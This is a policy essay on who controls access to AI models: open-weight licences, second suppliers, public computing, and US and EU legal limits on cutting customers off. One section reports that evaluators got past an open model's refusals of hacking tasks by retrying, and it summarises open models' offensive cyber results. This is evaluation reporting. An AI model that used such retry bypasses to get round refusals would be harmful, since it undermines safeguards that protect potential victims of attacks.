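Open-weight licences range from permissive to fairly restrictive. NVIDIA (2026) lets people use its models commercially and distribute modified versions, and claims no ownership of what the models produce. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets a company use the model internally for free. But a company that sells access to AI models must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Interconnected points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds this limit.

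The agreement gives Moonshot some control over hosted access, and may give the US government some too. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who is unsure whether courts would let the government ban the use of downloaded weights, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with a Chinese company is much easier to prohibit. If Washington put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American hosts would have to drop Kimi, while a firm with its own copy might have a good defence. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

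The developer of an open model can't switch off a downloaded copy if it thinks the user has broken the licence. It has to sue, and the user can keep working while a court hears both sides. The provider of a closed model can suspend the account first, and the customer has to contest the decision afterwards.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Criminals keep their access to an open model too, because the developer can no longer monitor or ban them. AISI warns that people can also remove the safeguards built into the model. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

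Open models can already carry out some cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small and poorly protected networks. Epoch AI found that another open model, GLM-5.3, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

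One reply is that defenders get a head start. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, and Barry later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Organisations with access to the best closed models can use that time to repair their systems. This helps only those that have access and use it, and the suspension in June cut many of them off for nearly three weeks.

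Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish weights, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

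Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Moonshot says it removed hacking material from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Users can't remove this safeguard as they can a filter, though a skilled group might train the missing ability back in. None of these replies shows that a release is safe. They make a reasonable case for publishing models that have passed serious tests, but a much weaker one for publishing a model whose first misuse could kill a great many people.

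### What a second supplier protects against

To connect an application to another model, a programmer may need to change only an address and a model name. Many programs send requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, and Moonshot's download page explains how to run Kimi behind an interface that accepts this format.

Checking whether the application still works takes longer. A program that sorts insurance claims might handle 980 of 1,000 test cases correctly with the old model but only 930 with the new one until the firm rewrites its instructions. The firm must also check the new provider's security and contract. It can do all this in advance. Gartner's *First Take* on the June suspension advised companies to pay for a minimum backup and design their systems for "instant crisis switchability".

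Good figures for the cost of switching are hard to find, and the evidence on how many firms are prepared is mixed. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites a finding by the investment firm a16z that 81% of large companies use three or more model families in 2026. Demirer and colleagues had found that most firms on OpenRouter used a single model in any month. The two studies cover different firms and periods, so both may be right. But a company whose lawyers use Claude and whose programmers use GPT may have no backup for either department, even though it has two suppliers.

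A second supplier doesn't help if the same government can stop both. MarketScale drew a more encouraging lesson from June, when OpenAI consulted officials and then previewed GPT-5.6 on schedule while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still unavailable. A customer with both suppliers was better off than one with only Anthropic. But OpenAI limited the preview to a small group at the government's request, so most customers could get neither company's newest model.

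Suppose a Canadian company normally uses Claude and wants a fallback:

| Fallback | If Anthropic bans the company | If Washington orders all American firms to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Another American provider | Works | Fails |
| An open model on an American cloud | Works | Fails, even if the data centre is in Canada |
| An open model on a Canadian cloud | Works | Probably works, unless the cloud fears losing its own American supplies |
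| An open model on its own chips | Works | Works, but the company may not be able to buy more chips |

The last two options usually cost more or require more skill. Most companies may reasonably decide that such an order is too unlikely to justify either option, but a hospital or an election office might decide otherwise.

### Public and national computing

Governments can also provide computing themselves. Their machines are large by scientific standards but have far less capacity than a hyperscaler. The table compares three of these machines in 2025 with Google's capacity at the end of that year, which Epoch AI estimated at about five million H100-equivalents. The table counts every public chip as one H100, which is crude but accurate enough for differences this large.

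| Public computing | AI chips | Share of Google's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany | About 24,000 | 0.5% |
| Aurora, a US government supercomputer | About 64,000 | 1.3% |
| IndiaAI Mission, subsidised chips for Indian firms and researchers | About 38,000 | 0.8% |

Europe and the United States have other public machines, but even ten the size of JUPITER would have about a twentieth of Google's capacity. The European Commission has planned "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, which would narrow the gap a little if Europe builds them and Google adds no capacity.

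Public computing could still be a useful emergency reserve. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for roughly a billion users. At the same ratio, JUPITER could serve about 14 million people and India's programme about 22 million. Both could probably serve more, since OpenAI also uses its chips for training. That capacity might keep hospitals and benefit offices running during a cutoff, though it wouldn't replace ChatGPT for a whole country. These machines aren't currently set up for emergency use. Scientists usually apply for supercomputer time months ahead, for a particular project, so a firm that suddenly lost its AI provider couldn't move there within days.

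In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work on advanced models without joining a private company. He concedes that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the budgets of the largest developers, but hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas those developers overlook. In a smaller precedent, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

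A public provider can become a gatekeeper too. Michigan's unemployment agency and Jharkhand's ration system, both public, cut off large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong. A ministry that runs the national AI service could refuse to serve an opposition newspaper, and might be harder to escape than a company if its free service had driven private competitors out of business. An independent body that allocates computing by published criteria would reduce this danger. So would releasing the weights of publicly funded models, as the Swiss did, because a later government couldn't take them back.

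### What changed after June 2026

The day after Fable 5 was suspended, Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported talk of a "wake-up call". Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) described similar worries in Britain. In India, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026), people proposed a $5 billion annual fund for domestic AI and called for more use of open models.

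RUSI lists two more concrete plans from around the same time. The European Commission announced a package that includes a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure, and a group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, said it would design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Neither announcement added any computing capacity that summer. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported on 19 June that French and German intelligence agencies were now working with European companies. Governments seldom arrange such partnerships within a week, so the suspension may not have caused this change.

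Customers did change suppliers in 2026, mostly for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported in July that companies were rethinking their use of the most powerful models because of cost, and that Uber had spent its whole AI budget for the year in four months. Gizmodo described businesses avoiding Fable 5 because cheaper models were good enough. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, but American developers' share there had been falling since January, well before the suspension.

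The suspension was a mild test. Gartner noted that Fable 5 had been available for only three days and that Anthropic's other public models kept working. Most large companies had not yet built anything important on Fable 5, according to Forrester's *Total Recall*. If the government had withdrawn a model that thousands of firms had relied on for a year, more of them would probably have moved.

### Sharing models and keeping some chips at home

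Where suppliers are hard to replace, the last few points of a gatekeeper's market share add the most to its power, so a country can greatly reduce its dependence with a fairly small alternative. That doesn't mean every country should build a complete AI industry. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. If 20 countries each spent $5 billion a year, the sum proposed in India, they would spend $100 billion a year on 20 models, most of them probably worse than one they could download for free.

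Once somebody has trained an open model, other countries can copy it almost for free, but a chip running that model for users in Chile can't serve users in Kenya at the same time. If 20 countries each train their own model, they do the same work 20 times, whereas their data centres mostly do work that would have needed chips somewhere anyway. Singapore's national programme has taken the cheaper course of building on Alibaba's open Qwen models.

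But Singapore relies on Alibaba to keep publishing its models. If Alibaba stopped, Singapore could go on using the versions it has, but it would need people who know how to improve them. Several countries could share the cost of one or two open models and train such people together, while each kept enough chips at home to run its hospitals and public offices through a cutoff. They would still have to buy most of those chips from Nvidia. A country that insisted on training its own frontier model would need many more chips.

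## Legal limits on refusing or conditioning access

If a provider bans the baker over her politics, a second supplier gives her somewhere else to go. The law might instead prevent the ban, or make the provider explain it and let her appeal. Six questions help to judge a restriction on access, whether it comes from a company or a government:

1. Is it tied to a harm that the service itself could cause?
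2. Did the gatekeeper publish the rule in advance?
3. Does the rule apply equally to everyone, including the gatekeeper's friends?
4. Does the person affected get an explanation?
5. Can that person appeal to somebody independent of the gatekeeper?
6. Does the restriction end by a set date unless the gatekeeper justifies it again?

A bad rule can meet several of these criteria. China publishes its rules for chatbots and applies them to every chatbot service offered to the public, and its officials would say that political unrest is a harm chatbots can cause. Independent appeal is probably the most valuable protection, because it lets somebody other than the gatekeeper decide what counts as harm. If a provider catches a customer designing a pathogen, it should cut him off without warning and perhaps without telling him how it found out, even though such a restriction may do badly on these criteria.

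### Conditions that American governments may not impose

In the United States, the Constitution's free speech protection restrains governments but not private companies. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, a government may not withhold a benefit to punish someone's speech, even if that person had no right to the benefit. In Perry v. Sindermann (1972), a public college in Texas declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had criticised its governing board. The Supreme Court held that he could challenge the decision even though he had no right to the job. A public AI service that dropped the baker over her post would face the same objection.

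Governments may still attach conditions to what they pay for. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could decide how groups used federal money they received to fight AIDS, but could not make them adopt a policy opposing prostitution as their own belief. By the same reasoning, a federal agency can probably insist on a politically neutral chatbot for its own staff. Its legal position would be much weaker if it refused to buy from a developer until the developer changed the answers it gave everybody else.

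Property law comes closest to requiring the "proper connection" that some theorists of coercion want. A town that demands land in exchange for a building permit must show that the demand is related to the building's effects and roughly proportional to them. Courts haven't extended this requirement to all government benefits.

Officials can also act indirectly by pressuring a company. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it because of its support for gun rights. According to the complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in Lloyd's other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. A regulator may criticise a group and urge companies to consider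 their reputations, but may not use regulatory power to make those companies punish the group for its opinions.

This would help the baker if an official told her AI provider to close her account. But she would have to prove it, and the provider might have had its own reasons. In Murthy v. Missouri, decided a few weeks later, people who blamed the federal government for the removal of their social media posts lost because they couldn't sufficiently connect the removals to the officials' pressure. Even with a good case, the baker might not get any money. An appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

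The doctrine also gives little protection to people outside the United States. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a Canadian company that lost access on the US government's orders would probably need a different legal argument.

### Powers that allow fast action

Most federal agencies must give notice of a new rule, consider comments and defend the rule in court if someone sues. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from these requirements. A company can appeal a restriction to a senior official in the Commerce Department, the agency that issued it. In court, the company is mostly limited to arguing that the government violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute. The government therefore didn't have to show a judge that its reasons were sound before it issued the June directive against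 Anthropic.

Congress created this exemption because exporters who hear about a control months in advance can ship everything first, and because courts are poorly placed to judge foreign threats. But the exemption covers slow decisions as well as urgent ones. The department had plenty of time to consult on its rule of 16 November, which extends export controls to some remote use of computing power in foreign data centres. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the rule as "long-awaited".

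In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the other powers a president could use without a new law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows broad sanctions in a declared emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from companies and put its own orders ahead of other customers'. A section of the Communications Act of 1934 might allow officials to seize or shut down computers in a national emergency, though Bullock and colleagues thought its use unlikely. They concluded that these powers, even combined, were not enough to create a full licensing system, and that presidents usually shouldn't create one without Congress. They also rated export controls as likely to be used further, as happened two years later.

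### A company's freedom to choose its customers

An American company may generally refuse a customer for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. Civil rights laws forbid refusals based on race or religion in many settings, but few places forbid refusals based on political opinion. A customer who is cut off could sue if the provider had promised her notice and given none. But most providers' contracts give them wide discretion, so in most states she would probably lose.

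American antitrust law sometimes requires a monopolist to deal with a competitor. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against the owner of three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado. The owner had stopped selling a profitable joint ticket with the fourth area, giving up sales to weaken its rival. In 2004 the Court described that case as near the outer limit of liability, and judges have rarely gone further.

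An AI customer would have trouble meeting this test. The provider must have monopoly power or come close to it, but several companies sell frontier models. The refusal must also harm competition, but the baker competes with other bakers, not with the provider. Hindering people who are building competing models, as Anthropic did with its hidden safeguard, is closer to the conduct antitrust law is meant to prevent, but a provider that did this would still have rivals.

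European courts are slightly more willing to intervene against dominant companies. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled against Google, which had refused to let an Italian app for electric-car charging work with its Android Auto system. The court held that a dominant company can break the law by refusing access to a platform it built for outsiders to use, even if competitors could survive without the platform. That reasoning might apply to an AI provider that invites thousands of businesses to build on its API, if the provider is dominant.

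Judges are more suspicious when competitors agree to refuse a customer than when one company refuses alone. If every AI provider agreed to refuse anyone on a shared list of banned users, a person on the list could not switch to another provider. But an agreement to withhold a model that helps people make pathogens might save lives, and antitrust law has no simple rule for distinguishing that agreement from the shared list.

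A pending lawsuit may test these limits. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement, since the Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour alone isn't enough. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to act. In July, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI development. A private promise between two chief executives to delay their next models would have much less protection.

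Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Existing law may already allow such discussions. Bullock and colleagues note that the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies, which shields them from antitrust suits. But the companies would then depend on the president's approval, which is a problem if one fears that a government will use AI companies for its own ends.

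### Treating AI providers as common carriers

Common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, must serve everyone who pays the standard price and follows reasonable rules. A telephone company can't disconnect a customer because of what she says on the phone. People who would apply this duty to AI point out that a few companies sell a service to the whole public on standard terms, and many customers can't easily replace it. The duty would directly address the problem of companies making access depend on unrelated demands.

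The main objection to treating AI providers as common carriers is that an AI model composes its own words instead of carrying its customers' words, as a telephone company does. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choice and arrangement of other people's posts as expression that the First Amendment protects. An AI provider could claim the same protection for what its model writes. A duty to serve everyone could also make it harder to refuse a suspected attacker, and someone would have to decide which of the provider's rules were reasonable. Even internet access isn't a common carrier service under federal law. In January 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the government's latest attempt to make it one.

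*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) criticizes lawmakers for treating AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, because each comparison brings rules that fit only part of what AI does. It proposes treating some advanced systems as a new kind of actor in society, alongside people, companies and the state. That seems less useful here, because a company or an official, not the model, decides to close an account.

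The comparison to common carriage works better for some layers than for others. A company that rents out chips is much like a common carrier, since it supplies capacity and the customer decides what to run. For models, a narrower duty might be enough. A law could forbid providers from excluding people for lawful opinions they express elsewhere, but still let providers enforce rules about how customers use the model, such as a ban on hacking.

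### Reasons, appeals and switching in the European Union

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights doesn't give the baker a direct claim either. Marciniak explains that the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but that not every private business decision can be challenged under it. Protection in other cases has to come from ordinary EU legislation.

The Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give reasons when they suspend an account because of information the user provided. The company must state the facts, the rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public, must give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and can't leave the response entirely to software. Users can then go to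 an independent dispute body, though its decision isn't binding.

The Act was written mainly for websites and social networks and doesn't mention AI assistants, so the protection depends on how regulators and courts classify each feature:

| If the assistant counts as | A suspended user would get |
|---|---|
| A hosting service, because it stores conversations and files | Reasons |
| An online platform, because it also publishes what users make | Reasons, an internal appeal and an outside dispute body |
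| A search engine | None of these, though a very large one must assess its risks and undergo audits |

One product may fall into all three categories. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the 45 million at which stricter duties can begin. But those duties wouldn't require OpenAI to tell a suspended user why she had lost her account. The right to reasons also covers only restrictions based on what the user provided, so it wouldn't help a firm that Anthropic excludes because of its Chinese owner.

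The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. Providers must let a customer switch with no more than two months' notice, normally complete the transfer within 30 days, and keep the customer's data available for at least another 30. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching. The Act covers software sold over the internet as well as rented computers, so it probably applies to many AI services. The customer can take its own data but not the provider's model, and still has to rewrite and test whatever it built on the old service.

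These rules help customers who have time to plan, but they would do much less for a firm like Nayara, which lost access to its data overnight.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on the details:

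| Proposal | Who tests models | When the government could block one | Binding federal safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Independent verification organisations | If it is dangerous | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before any release, since each model needs approval | Approval works as a licence |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | If the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous | Yes, set by the government |

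Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That would be an improvement if it made the criteria public, and a setback if it only gave officials a stronger legal basis for the same discretion. SAFE, which goes furthest, would let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

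The comparison by Hashim and colleagues doesn't cover what a developer could do about being blocked. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises "due process" and says the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Unless a bill provides otherwise, ordinary administrative law would let the developer sue and argue that the decision was arbitrary. This is more recourse than export-control law offers. The baker would still have trouble suing, because somebody else would have lost permission to sell the model.

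A new procedure is also of limited use if officials can bypass it. Even if Congress passed SAFE with strict court review, the Commerce Department could send another export-control letter instead. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply to every restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used". Without such a clause, a government with a weak case would have an incentive to use the older export-control power.

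Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) says the July version of the bill counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. To reach that threshold in 100 days, a company would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100s running at a realistic 40% of their peak speed. Officials can't easily manipulate a numerical threshold to punish a critic, though it could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

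The regulator would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that requiring a model to pass a test before release is effective only if the agency can keep up with every release. It adds that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. A short-staffed agency may also unintentionally favor companies its officials already know by answering them first.

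Other campaigners and lawmakers want broadly similar powers. In September a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, asked senators for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas the three later proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. None of these proposals is law, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

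### Emergency orders that expire

The main objection to notice and appeal is that they take too long. If someone is using a model to attack hospitals, the response should not wait weeks for a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

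The objection is right about the first few days but much weaker about the following months. A US federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it. An order against a model could likewise take effect immediately and lapse unless the government persuaded a judge that the danger was real and still present.

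A short shutdown order can also be justified by weaker evidence than a long one. Suppose an attack would do 1,000 units of damage, most of the danger falls in the first few days, before defenders have repaired their systems, and each day of a mistaken shutdown does 1 unit of damage. Under the rule for setting a filter's threshold, a two-day shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.2%, because 2/(2 + 1,000) is about 0.002. A 100-day shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance is above 9%. An official who has only a worrying report may therefore be justified in ordering a shutdown for a few days, but not for months.

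With a 14-day limit, the June directive would have expired on 26 June, four days before the government lifted it. To extend it, officials would have had to give a judge their reasons. Some of those reasons may have been secret, but judges can read classified evidence in private. Judges might still defer to the government on technical questions they don't understand, so the court would need its own experts.

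The expiry date does little to limit the order if the official who issued it can also renew it. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. Expiry is also risky for open-weight models, because if an order against publishing one lapses by mistake, nobody can recall the weights once they are published. For such releases, it would be safer to keep the order in force until the judge rules, and to give the judge a firm deadline.

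### Access for people who test the gatekeepers

A right of appeal helps people who know they have been treated unfairly. The baker may know only that her account was closed, not that the same thing happened to hundreds of other critics of the government, so somebody has to compare cases.

A researcher could open matched accounts that differ only in their owners' public opinions, use them in the same way and count the suspensions. If a provider suspended 1% of ordinary accounts and 2% of its critics' accounts, the researcher would need about 2,300 accounts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But OpenAI lets a person verify only one account, and Anthropic looks for large networks of fake ones. These checks against criminals and copiers would also block the experiment, unless the provider agreed to it or the researcher recruited thousands of volunteers.

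The provider can also retaliate. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A researcher who needs the same account for later papers has a reason to leave out results that embarrass the provider, even if nobody asks. Marciniak adds that universities that rely on free cloud credits may drift towards research that suits the company providing them.

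Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators need freedom over their methods and findings, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to continue their work over time. They studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Researchers who designed a test never had more than partial independence when others controlled the computing, data, funding or model access it needed. The sample is small and covers only well-documented projects. In a 2025 exercise among national AI safety institutes, Kenya's researchers wrote test tasks about fraud and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves. An institute that couldn't run a model would depend on others to check whether the model treats Kenyan users worse than other users.

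One remedy is a legal safe harbour, which would stop providers from suing or banning people who test their systems in good faith. Criminals would claim to be researchers, so an independent body might have to register each study beforehand. The Digital Services Act offers a partial model. It lets vetted researchers demand data from the largest platforms and search engines for studies of certain risks, and the companies don't choose who is vetted.

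Auditors could also work inside the companies. Senator Adam Schiff called for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), before introducing the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A developer can end the contract of an auditor it hires, and an auditor that looks only for dangerous capabilities may never check whether the company has been suspending its critics' access.
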